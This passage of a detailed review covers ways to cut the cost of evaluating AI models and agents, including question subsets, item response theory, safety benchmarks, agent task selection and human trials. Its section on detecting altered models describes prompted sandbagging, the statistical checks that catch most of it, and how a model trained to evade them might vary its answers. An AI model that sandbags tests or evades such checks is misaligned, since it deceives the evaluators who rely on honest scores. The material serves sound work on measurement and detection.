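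Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each new model was to the old ones. For each pair, they took the share of questions that both models passed or both failed, and corrected it for chance agreement. Two models that each pass 80% of the questions independently would agree on 68% of them. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. For almost every method except the plain random sample, errors tended to be larger for new models that were less similar to the old ones.

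The paper concludes that no method beats a plain random sample with twice as many questions, even when the new models resemble the old ones. Its averages contradict this. Random sampling plus regression had an error of 2.9 points with 50 questions, compared with 3.3 for a plain random sample of 100. The claim holds for the stronger models, where the plain sample of 100 had an error of 3.1 points and the best result with 50 questions was 4.0.

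### A weighted estimator that limits the damage

The weighted estimator, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), divides each prediction error by the question's chance of being tested. In a simple random sample, every question has the same chance of being tested, and AIPW is the same as prediction-powered inference with its full correction.

CollabEval uses matrix completion for its predictions, whereas Zhang and colleagues fit a separate regression for each new model. The inputs for each question are the older models' results on it, and fitting the regression to the new model's own 50 results sets the weight given to each older model. If the older models' results don't help, the predictions become nearly the same for every question, and the estimate falls back to the plain average. The other regression lacks this protection because it depends on a relationship found in old models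 also holding for the new one.

In the first experiment, the weighted estimator reduced the average error by 30%, so 50 questions worked about as well as 100 random ones. With stronger models, the reduction was 13%, so 50 questions worked about as well as 65 random ones. The gain was small but consistent, with the estimator beating the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks.

With 200 questions, the reduction for stronger models was only 2%. Several of the benchmarks have fewer than 500 questions, so 200 questions cover a large share and leave little to predict. The estimator is more useful on large benchmarks. On ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images, its average error with 50 images was lower than that of a plain random sample of 100. But for the models least similar to the old ones, the larger random sample was more accurate.

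Zhang and colleagues use the same 50 results to fit the regression and to correct it. The resulting bias may not be negligible in such a small sample, and cross-prediction would avoid it.

### Judging questions by their content

Another response is to rely less on old models' results and more on the content of the questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, train a model to predict a question's IRT difficulty from its text. Evaluators can use these difficulties to put scores from different subsets on the same scale, which matters because 70% on easy questions may reflect less ability than 60% on hard ones.

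They also train a generator that writes new questions of a chosen difficulty. Across 22 benchmarks and 183 models, they report more reliable and efficient measurements than averaging scores on a subset gives. In the abstract, they report no separate result for models stronger than those used for fitting. The predictor learns from earlier models' answers what makes a question difficult, so it could be inaccurate if different things make questions difficult for new models.

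*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) chooses questions without using any model's past results. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. The method groups questions with similar ratings and tests the new model on one from each group. It uses the answers to estimate how the model's chance of success falls as each demand rises, then combines these predictions with the weighted score from the groups.

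Bean and colleagues tested it on the 95 newest of the same 395 leaderboard models. The table gives the average error in points:

| Questions asked | Random sample | tinyBenchmarks | Scales++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 143 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 287 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 573 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Scales++ clearly beat random sampling only with the smallest set. TinyBenchmarks did worse than random sampling with 143 or more questions. Maia Polo and colleagues had found that 180 questions were enough to estimate scores on this leaderboard with an error of about two points. Bean and colleagues let each method choose questions from all six benchmarks at once instead of fixing the number from each, which may explain some of the difference between the two results.

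The ratings take 16 calls to GPT-4o per question, or about 459,000 calls for the whole leaderboard, while running 300 models on every question to fit an IRT model takes 8.6 million. Random sampling needs no preparation, and it would need only about 50 more questions per model to match the accuracy Scales++ reaches with 72. If every call costs the same, as Bean and colleagues assume, the ratings save money only after about 9,000 model evaluations. A cheaper version, in which a small neural network predicts the ratings, processes the whole leaderboard in under 20 minutes. Ratings would also be easier to justify for agent tasks that cost several dollars each to run.

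The 95 newest models were not necessarily stronger than the others. Bean and colleagues came closer to testing the method on stronger models when they ran six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4o rated the exam's questions, which are beyond its abilities. With 1% of the questions, Scales++ had an error of 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random sampling. With 2%, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2, a difference within the noise. These results are encouraging, but six models are too few to show how often the method would fail.

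### Letting the answers choose the next question

In adaptive testing, the evaluator updates the estimate of the model's ability after each answer, then asks the question that is most informative at that ability, usually one the model has about an even chance of answering correctly. Weak and strong models therefore get different questions.

A model stronger than all its predecessors soon reaches questions that none of them answered correctly. Some of these may be only slightly too hard for the older models and others much harder, but the older models failed them all, so their results don't show which are which. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which uses adaptive testing mainly to follow models during training, describes this limitation and recommends regularly refitting the IRT model with newer results. Refitting requires someone to run strong models on many of the hardest questions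 first, so it doesn't help with the first model to reach them.

Wu and colleagues' adaptive method, described earlier, corrects for bad predictions, but they too tested it with a split by date rather than by strength.

### Three abilities behind eight safety benchmarks

In the largest study of this kind on safety, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. Some benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, others whether they answer truthfully, and others whether they refuse harmless requests.

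They fitted a separate IRT model to each benchmark and looked for common patterns in the resulting abilities. One pattern explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three after the benchmarks involved:

- Refusal strictness is high for models that score well on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which contain harmful requests, and poorly on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful.
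- Truthfulness combines TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests.
- Contextual harm combines AdvBench, a further set of harmful requests, with the health benchmark Health-ORSC.

It is uncertain whether there are three patterns. Some of their statistical criteria favoured two, and they consider it well established only that there are at least two. Do-Not-Answer was grouped with TruthfulQA, which suggests that the patterns' names are only rough labels.

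But refusal strictness clearly affects benchmark scores in opposite directions. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other and at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard. The scores partly cancel out when all three are averaged, and a developer could raise an average dominated by harmful requests just by making the model refuse more of everything. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the scores on OR-Bench-Hard before averaging all eight benchmarks. With 25 random questions, this raised the ranking's correlation with the full ranking from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any method of choosing questions gave.

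### How much of a safety score 25 questions recover

For each of the three abilities, they then built a fixed test of 25 questions, or 75 in total, which is less than 2% of the suite. They chose the questions using three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest:

| Ability | Error with chosen questions | Error with random questions | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
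|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

These are root-mean-square errors. In an online summary, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe them as about 5% of a standard deviation, but this seems inconsistent with the rankings. An error that small would give correlations above 0.99, and a correlation of 0.94 implies an error of about a third of a standard deviation. The errors are more likely on the scale of the scores, where 1 is perfect, which would mean the tests are typically off by four to seven points out of 100.

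Adaptive tests needed even fewer questions. With ten questions, 97% to 99% fewer than in the full benchmarks, they estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions did. The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% with 25 questions. With 50, random sampling did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. According to the same online summary, a separate study, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), recovered full rankings of models at over 80% lower cost.

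Using so few models to choose the questions that discriminate best carries the same risk as reporting the best of 40 policies. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models in half, fitted IRT to each half, and picked the 25 questions that best separated strong from weak models in the first half. In the second half, these questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding assumptions that limit extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%, and they used that version throughout.

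Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the held-out models at random, so the study doesn't test whether the shortened question set would work on stronger or newer models. The newest Claude models in the pool were Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. They say that future models would need a new calibration.

### Detecting altered models

IRT also gives the probability of each answer, so it can be used to spot suspicious patterns. If a model fails questions it had a 95% chance of passing and passes others where its chance was 10%, it may not be behaving normally, even if its total score is ordinary. Test designers use a person-fit statistic to measure how improbable the whole pattern is for someone of that ability.

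Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on models that were sandbagging, meaning that they behaved differently during a test. They used the system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every question in some runs, only to the model's weakest category of harm in others, and only when a certain phrase appeared in others. They set the threshold so that the check would also flag 10% of unaltered models.

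| Where the model was more cautious | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Its weakest category only | 28 of 31 runs |
| Questions with the phrase only | 29 of 30 runs |
| Every question | 11 of 31 runs |

A model that is more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a higher ability, so person-fit misses most of these cases. Comparing the model's ability on a 40-question test with its past ability caught 84% of them, but this comparison requires a trustworthy earlier result. Using both checks together caught 94% to 97% of the runs of each kind. An evaluator who screens 40 unaltered models with person-fit alone should expect about four false alarms.

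A third check compares a model's answers with stored answers to the same questions, to see whether a provider has changed the model without changing its name. With 500 questions, it correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. It also found one service whose results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions differed from two months earlier, compared with the 2.0% expected by chance.

Prompts induced all the sandbagging. A model trained to evade detection could vary its answers more carefully, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't claim that their checks would catch it.

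### The failures behind a recovered score

A recovered safety score estimates how many questions a policy fails, but the evaluator may need to know which ones. Suppose a policy refuses 95% of harmful requests. The 25-question test of refusal strictness has a typical error of 4.7 points, about as large as the policy's 5% failure rate. The test can distinguish this policy from one that refuses 70%, but not reliably from one that refuses 99%.

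Even an exact score would not identify which questions a model fails. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared 8,911 pairs of models and found 41 pairs that a 40-question test could not distinguish on any of the eight benchmarks. The median pair of these 41 still had different results on 1,052 questions, about a fifth of the suite.

Some of those differences are noise. Across repeated runs of the same service, results changed on a median of 2.8% of questions on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA. If the other benchmarks are as stable as Do-Not-Answer, two runs of the same model would differ on roughly 300 questions from noise alone. That would leave about 700 questions on which two models with similar safety scores behave differently. For example, one model might help with a fraud but refuse a request about weapons, while the other does the reverse.

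An adaptive test partly targets failures. For a very safe policy, it picks the questions where the predicted chance of failure is closest to 50%, which are the requests that other safe models most often got wrong. It is therefore likely to find weaknesses that are common among similar models. But it does not favor requests that only this policy mishandles, because the other models' results make them look easy.

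Preparing the data can also hide failures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions on which every model had the same result, because these can't help rank the models, but this would also remove any harmful request that every model answers. They also collected only one answer per question, with randomness set to zero, so their data can't be used to find a harmful request that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

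A single ability score may not be enough to describe a language model's results, even within one benchmark. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines this for HarmBench, using statistical models that give each language model separate abilities for three types of question or seven kinds of harm. It also compares groups of language models with the same estimated overall ability to see whether one group passes a particular question more often than another. If so, the overall score leaves out something that affects results on that question.

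Finding every failure can be quite cheap for chat models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, so one pass through all 5,255 questions produces at most 5.4 million tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million, that is at most $54, plus the cost of reading the prompts and judging the answers. A developer who checks hundreds of training versions may prefer the short test, but before a release it makes sense to run every question and read the failures.

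## Experiments on long agent tasks

Running an agent through every scenario is rarely cheap. At the median costs Ndzomga compiled, running one agent through seven HAL benchmarks costs about $800, and a developer who changes a prompt has to pay that again to retest the agent. Shorter tests would therefore save the most on agent benchmarks, but these are also harder to shorten than sets of questions.

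One reason is that agent benchmarks are small. An evaluator can drop 99% of MMLU's questions and still have over 100 left. The eight agent benchmarks that Ndzomga studied have between 45 and 307 tasks, so the same cut would leave at most three in each.

Past results are scarce too. Seven of the eight benchmarks had results for only 13 to 38 agents, so we can only roughly estimate how hard each task is. If agents pass a task 20% of the time, there is a one-in-four chance that at least four out of 13 will pass it, which would make the task seem medium in difficulty.

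An agent's results on the same task also vary between runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, gives each agent five attempts at every task. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of Terminal-Bench's agent-task pairs include both successes and failures. Most HAL benchmarks recorded only one attempt per pair.

Finally, the scaffold affects the results, and which scaffold does better can depend on the reasoning effort. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 50 computer-use tasks with two scaffolds. At low effort, it scored 61.8% with a simple scaffold that calls the model directly and 75.6% with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding. At medium effort, it scored 75.6% with the simple scaffold and 67.6% with Codex. With only 50 tasks, some of this could be noise, but an evaluator can't assume that a scaffold adds a fixed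 number of points.

### Keeping the tasks of medium difficulty

Ndzomga proposes running new agents only on the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. In item response theory, a task is most informative when the odds of passing it are about even, and tasks with a pass rate of 30% or 70% still carry 84% as much information as those at 50%.

The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, with the smallest reduction on TAU-bench Airline (customer-service conversations) and the largest on USACO (programming contest problems). On the six benchmarks with cost data, this would save about $447 per agent if cost falls in proportion to the number of tasks. Ndzomga fixed the band before looking at the results. In a later check, a wider band, from 10% to 90%, reproduced the rankings slightly better but removed only about 30% of the tasks.

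To test this rule and several alternatives, Ndzomga predicted agents' full results from subsets of tasks, always choosing the tasks without using the results of the agents being predicted. The five tests move further and further from the data behind the choice:

| Agents to predict | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Rank correlation (Kendall) | R² of predicted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, from others with the same scaffold | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
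| One agent, from all the others | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| A random fifth of the agents, from the rest | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| All agents with one scaffold, from agents with other scaffolds | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Each new agent, from those that came before it | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

These figures somewhat overstate typical performance, because they use whichever selection method did best on each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods, the Spearman correlations were 0.85 to 0.91 and the R² values were 0.46 to 0.74.

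Spearman's correlation compares the agents' ranks in the two lists. Kendall's correlation, τ, compares the order of each pair of agents. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (τ + 1)/2, so a τ of 0.80 means that 90% are in the right order. Among 40 policies there are 780 pairs, so about 78 would be in the wrong order. Many of these are probably pairs of policies that perform similarly, and Srinivasan and Menzies found that even a full benchmark could not separate 40% of its pairs.

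### Why the order survives when the scores do not

R² is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the squared prediction errors to the sum of the squared differences between the agents' scores and their average. An R² of 0.54 means the typical error is about two thirds of the standard deviation of the agents' scores.

Suppose three agents score 40, 50 and 60 on the full benchmark, and the predictions are 50, 60 and 70. The predicted order is correct, but the squared errors add up to 300, while the squared differences between the actual scores and their average add up to only 200, so R² is −0.5. Ndzomga suggests that something similar happens in practice when dropping tasks or changing the scaffold stretches or shifts all the scores. This makes the predicted values inaccurate but preserves the order, unless some agents gain much more than others, as seems to happen in the Luna results.

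However, a change of scaffold can't be the whole explanation, because the lowest R² comes from the random split, where agents with the same scaffold can be on both sides. A fifth of the agents on a HAL benchmark is only three to eight agents, and R² is unstable in groups that small.

The evidence about new scaffolds comes mostly from Terminal-Bench, which had 23 scaffolds, while each HAL benchmark had two. On Terminal-Bench, the medium-difficulty rule had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 for both unseen scaffolds and later agents. In the three and a half months after launch, developers added 51 agents with 17 new types of scaffold.

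These high correlations may seem surprising, because single tasks are only weakly related. The average correlation between two tasks ranged from 0.03 on Online Mind2Web to 0.30 on Terminal-Bench, so an agent's success on one task is a poor guide to its success on another. Averaging over many tasks makes up for this. If every two tasks have correlation c and all tasks vary equally between agents, then the score on k random tasks out of m has a correlation with the full score of

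r = √( k(1 + (m − 1)c) / (m(1 + (k − 1)c)) )

This gives 0.91 for the 95 of 300 tasks that the rule kept on Online Mind2Web, and 0.98 for the 39 of 89 it kept on Terminal-Bench. Ndzomga measured rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.98, respectively, for tasks chosen by the rule, and average correlations of 0.81 and 0.98 for random tasks.

Part of the correlation is automatic, because the full score includes the results on the 95 tasks. Even if the tasks had nothing in common (c = 0), the formula would give 0.56. A stricter comparison uses a fresh set of 300 similar tasks. Under the same assumptions, scores on the fresh set would correlate at 0.82 with scores on the 95 tasks and at 0.90 with scores on the original 300. Shortening the benchmark therefore makes it somewhat less accurate for predicting results on new tasks, and a comparison with the old benchmark understates this loss.

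### Where the rule helps and where it fails

On Terminal-Bench, random tasks ranked the agents as well as tasks of medium difficulty did. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, they did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.94 against 0.95. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty worked much better on Online Mind2Web and on CoreBench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research (0.90 against 0.78 for random tasks). It is also more predictable, because some random draws do badly. The worst of Ndzomga's on Online Mind2Web had a correlation of 0.54.

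Searching for the tasks that best predicted earlier agents' scores worked slightly better than the rule on Terminal-Bench, which had 101 agents, but much worse on Online Mind2Web (0.61), which had 22. With so few agents, some tasks predict the scores well by chance, and the search selects them.

The rule failed on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. Only four of its 65 tasks had pass rates between 30% and 70%, and the correlation fell to 0.74. Ndzomga left SciCode out of the main results for the rule and recommends a wider band, as wide as 15% to 85%, when fewer than a tenth of the tasks qualify. The evaluator also needs full runs of five to ten agents to use the rule, and about 15 for the choice of tasks to be stable.

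### Checking one agent after a change

A developer can't tell from a ranking whether a new prompt has lowered an agent's success rate. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate that rate from a subset of benchmark tasks, using the step-by-step records (trajectories) of the agent's earlier runs.

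The method first groups the tasks by how many earlier runs solved them. It then removes words that give away the result, such as "passed", from the run records and converts each record into a list of numbers that represents what the agent did. From each group, it picks the tasks whose records are closest to the group's average, and the number picked is proportional to the group's size. The subset is meant to have the right mix of easy and hard tasks, with typical behaviour at each level of difficulty.

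The main data were 13 runs on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified. Six of them used the scaffold OpenHands with different models or settings, and seven covered five different scaffolds. Ayyad and colleagues drew 1,000 test suites of 250 tasks each, chose subsets using earlier runs, and compared each subset's success rate with the whole suite's in later runs. The table shows the median error (root mean square, in points) when the subset was a tenth of the suite, or 25 tasks:

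| How they chose the tasks | New model or settings | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| At random within groups by past success | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Closest to each group's average record | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from grouping tasks by past success, which doesn't require the records. With 30% of the tasks and a new scaffold, using the records to choose tasks was no better than drawing them at random within the groups (2.2 points versus 2.1).

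The records do more to prevent large errors. In one unlucky draw within the groups, the model Kimi K2 had solved all 12 chosen tasks, so the estimate was 100% when the true rate was 43%. The tasks closest to the average gave 42%. When the model or settings changed, the largest error on any later run was typically about 9 points with the records, 10 with an ordinary draw and 16 with an unlucky one.

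Even so, a subset this small can detect only large changes. On average, 21% of tasks had different outcomes in two runs with different models or settings. If a change to the agent flips the outcomes of a fifth of the tasks at random but makes no difference overall, the difference between the old and new versions' scores on the same 25 random tasks has a standard error of about nine percentage points. That is too large to detect a real drop from 60% to 57%.

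Ayyad and colleagues also warn that typical tasks may not reveal the unusual failures of a new scaffold. They tried reserving a tenth of the places in the subset for the most unusual tasks, but this made the average error 13% larger than drawing randomly within the groups when they tested a new scaffold on 30% of the tasks.

### Tasks that expose failures

An evaluator may instead want to find as many failures as possible, to study and fix them. Asgari and colleagues compared 14 ways of choosing tasks, both for finding failures and for estimating the success rate, on ten benchmarks with 12 to 101 agents each. None of the 14 needs earlier results, so they can all be used on a new benchmark.

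One of them, Category Partition, sorts tasks by features such as the software project, the length of the description and whether it includes an error message, then takes one task from each category in turn. Another asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to rate each task on five kinds of difficulty and runs the hardest first. Asgari and colleagues also tried a version of Ndzomga's rule, which does use earlier results, by running the tasks with past pass rates closest to 50%. These are the median results for 13 agents on 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

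| Tasks chosen | Error in success rate (points) | Failures found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 | 27.4 | $45 |
| By Category Partition | 1.8 | 29.0 | $47 |
| Past pass rate closest to 50% | 12.6 | 39.8 | $63 |
| Rated hardest by Sonnet 5 | 25.8 | 53.0 | $80 |

The hardest tasks revealed nearly twice as many failures as random ones but made the agents look far worse than they were. They also cost more to run than random tasks, but less than the $225 for all 500 tasks. Sonnet 5's ratings cost about $8, and an evaluator can reuse them for every later agent.

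The best tasks for ranking agents are different from the best for finding failures because a ranking needs tasks on which agents differ:

| Share of agents that pass the task | Chance that a run shows a failure | Information about ability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.05 |

A task that nearly every agent fails will almost certainly expose a failure but barely helps to rank agents, so these two purposes need different tasks. Estimating the average score requires a third selection, with easy, medium and hard tasks in the same proportions as the full benchmark.

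This also explains why choosing tasks with pass rates near 50% yielded more failures than choosing at random on SWE-bench Verified, but fewer on SWE-Bench Pro (64 against 89). The median agent fails 27% of tasks on Verified and 73% on Pro. The error of 12.6 points does not contradict Ndzomga, who recommends the rule for rankings and advises against reporting the raw score on the subset.

Category Partition had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks, but on USACO its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random tasks. The method picks one fixed list of tasks per benchmark, so if the list is too easy, it's too easy for nearly every agent. The significance tests treat 298 pairs of agent and benchmark as independent evidence, although 101 of them share the same list of Terminal-Bench tasks. I would therefore trust random sampling more on a new benchmark, unless the categories can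 be checked in some way.

"Failure" here means only that the agent did not complete the task. Running the hardest tasks first mostly shows the limits of an agent's ability. If an airline agent pays out on a false claim in an otherwise simple conversation, a judge that rates difficulty would put that conversation near the end of the list.

### Fifty tasks out of 295, or 52 out of 63

Aggarwal and colleagues set a target for accuracy and looked for the smallest subset that met it. They describe each computer-use task by the scores that past agents got on it, and choose a subset that minimises the energy distance, a measure of how much two collections differ:

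2 × (average distance from subset tasks to all tasks) − (average distance within the subset) − (average distance within the full benchmark)

The first term favours tasks that resemble the rest of the benchmark, and the second penalises near-duplicates. To set the size of the subset, they left out one agent at a time, chose tasks using the others, and estimated the left-out agent's results. They required these estimates to have a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full results, at the chosen size and with one task more or fewer.

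OSWorld needed 50 of its 295 tasks, which cut evaluation time by 84.9%. CUA-World needed 26 of 143 and MyPCBench 38 of 184. But OSWorld2, which has longer tasks, needed 52 of 63, about as many as OSWorld, which is nearly five times as large. As with random sampling, precision depends mainly on how many tasks the evaluator runs, not on their share of the benchmark.

The saving is therefore smallest where tasks are most expensive. GPT-6 Astra cost $0.71 per OSWorld task at its highest-scoring setting and $7.39 per OSWorld2 task at high effort. At those prices, the subset reduces the cost of a run from $209 to $36 on OSWorld, but only from $466 to $384 on OSWorld2.

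The order of the top agents can be unreliable even when the rank correlation across many agents is 0.95. Over five runs of the 50 OSWorld tasks, Astra at low effort scored 90.8% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Its best setting scored 91.6%, a difference of less than half a standard deviation. An automated search for better ways to choose tasks improved results in validation, but the improvements did not carry over to a held-out model.

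### When abilities outgrow the subset

Ndzomga found that ranking agents on only the hardest tasks worked worst, with an average rank correlation of 0.64, because most agents failed all of those tasks. But this result comes from past agents, and a better agent may differ from its rivals mainly on the hardest tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has 20 easy tasks, 40 of medium difficulty and 40 hard ones that no earlier agent has solved. Two new agents each pass all the easy tasks and 38 of the medium ones, but one also solves 20 of the hard tasks and the other only four. Their full scores are 78 and 62, while a prediction based on their medium-task scores and earlier agents' results would give both about 58.

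In the Lean proofs, a rule based on the other eight models' pass rates would have dropped every task that only GPT-6 Astra solved.

Ndzomga acknowledges that a large jump in agents' ability can invalidate the chosen tasks, and recommends occasionally running the full set of tasks and making a new selection if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. One warning sign is new agents passing nearly all the medium-difficulty tasks. A task with a 95% pass rate provides only about a fifth as much information as one with a 50% pass rate.

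A cheaper safeguard is to keep a random sample of the hard tasks and weight their results. In the example, the evaluator could add ten of the 40 hard tasks and count each one four times. The stronger agent would pass about five of them and the weaker one about one, which would usually be enough to show the difference. The groups that Ayyad and colleagues use similarly include, in proportion to their share of the benchmark, tasks that no earlier run solved. These tasks will often be the most expensive to run, and they will produce only failures until an agent improves enough to solve some of them.

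## Tests that need people

An evaluator can repeat a test with a software agent because it starts every run in the same state, but a person who has played an airline customer once knows what to expect the next time. People also differ widely in skill. They get tired and have time for only a few policies each, so no participant can fill a row or column of a large score matrix.

Their time costs money too. For *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues paid 114 people an average of $10.74 each to play a cooking game with AI partners for 31 minutes. At that rate, a half-hour conversation with one of the airline's agents would cost about $10, three times the HAL price, and the project's 100,000 trials would cost about $1 million.

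### Sharing the policies among participants

In a between-subject design, each participant interacts with only one policy, so experience with one policy can't affect how they respond to another. Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, but differences between people add noise to every comparison.

That noise can be much larger than the effect. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) uses a game in which a person and an agent land a spacecraft together, with the agent firing the main engine and the person firing the side thrusters. In pilot games, players' average scores spanned several hundred points. With artificial partners, the best of four ways of training the agent averaged 252 points and the worst averaged 228. If players' averages have a standard deviation of 100 points, a between-subject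 study needs about 270 people per training method for an 80% chance of detecting a 24-point gap, even if nothing else adds noise.

In a within-subject design, every participant interacts with every policy, so the evaluator can compare scores from the same person, and differences in skill between people cancel out. If participants' scores under two policies correlate at 0.6, comparing the policies takes a fifth as many people as a between-subject study, but each person does twice the work.

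This saving depends on an assumption about carry-over, the effect of one policy on how the participant does with the next. Suppose half the participants meet policy A and then B, and the other half meet B and then A. If practice makes everyone ten points better the second time, A and B benefit equally and the effect cancels. But suppose A always asks for the booking number first. People who have met A have the number ready when they meet B, which raises B's score by another ten points, while meeting B first does nothing for A. A's measured lead is then ten points too small in one half of the sample and correct in the other, so the average is five points too small. If c_A is the carry-over from A to B and c_B the carry-over from B to A, then

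measured lead of A = true lead + (c_B − c_A)/2

Randomizing the order or adding participants will not remove this bias. The evaluator can avoid it by analyzing only the first policy each person encountered, but this discards half the data and makes the study between-subject again.

With 40 policies at half an hour each, a full within-subject study would take 20 hours per participant. An incomplete block design gives each person only some of the policies, in overlapping groups chosen so that all the policies can still be compared. For example, each person could try four policies, with every pair of policies tried by exactly one person. Each person who tries a given policy also tries three of the other 39, so each policy needs 13 participants. Such a design exists, and it needs 40 × 13/4 = 130 people in total.

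Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and again correlate at 0.6 within a person. These designs all give each policy 13 conversations:

| Design | People | Time per person | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy each | 520 | 30 minutes | 9.8 points |
| Four policies each | 130 | 2 hours | 7.1 points |
| All 40 policies each | 13 | 20 hours | 6.2 points |

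The incomplete design keeps most of the advantage of the full one, for about $5,400 in pay. A standard error of 7.1 points is still too large to separate policies less than 14 points apart. The calculation also assumes that a skilled participant raises every policy's score by the same amount, like the offsets in BenchPress. If frequent flyers do better with policy A and first-time flyers with policy B, the extra variation adds noise, and the averages don't show that the policies suit different customers.

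Simmons and colleagues plan a related design for 100 people. They have 40 agents, ten copies from each of four training methods, and sort them into ten sets with one copy per method. Each person plays 20 short games with each agent in one set, in random order. The study compares methods well because everyone plays with all four, but it compares individual copies poorly because copies in different sets never share a player. The analysis will adjust for how many games a person has already played, which accounts for general practice but not for habits picked up from a particular partner.

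Having only ten copies also limits the precision. If copies trained in the same way differ by a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two methods has a standard error of at least 20 × √(2/10) ≈ 9 points, no matter how many people play.

### What one comparison can cost

A within-subject design is impossible for some questions. For example, a beginner who has learned a laboratory procedure with an AI model's help can't then attempt it as a beginner without the model.

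*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from language models. Hong and colleagues describe it as the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and were either short or had no more than ten participants. About four people succeeded with a language model (5.2%) and about five without one (6.6%).

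To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.052 × 0.948 + 0.066 × 0.934) / (0.066 − 0.052)²

or about 4,400 people. Both groups together would be 58 times the size of the actual trial. With about 76 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only a rise from 6.6% to around 22%, so it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

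Hong and colleagues also estimated that novices succeeded 1.4 times as often on a typical task within the work when they had a language model, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model could therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Frontier models already outperformed experts on written tests of biological protocols and troubleshooting, but the trial could not establish whether that knowledge helped novices at the bench.

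The number of participants needed depends heavily on how common success is. Detecting a 1.4-fold increase in the success rate takes about 2,200 people per group if the rate rises from 5% to 7%, but only 90 if it rises from 50% to 70%. Scoring intermediate steps that many participants complete therefore requires far fewer people than scoring only the final result, although a model might help people with the early steps and not with the last one.

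### Agents as stand-ins for people

Because human tests are expensive, researchers who build cooperative agents usually test them with artificial partners first. Testing an agent with a copy of itself is the obvious method, and it can be badly misleading. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains why with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth one point, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together can settle on any of the nine better levers and win every time. With a stranger who has settled on one of the nine at random, the same agent wins only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger, because it's the only one that both players can pick out without having met.

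Hu and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods and tested them by cross-play, which means pairing agents that trained separately. The maximum score is 25:

| Training method | With its training partner | With separately trained agents |
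|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

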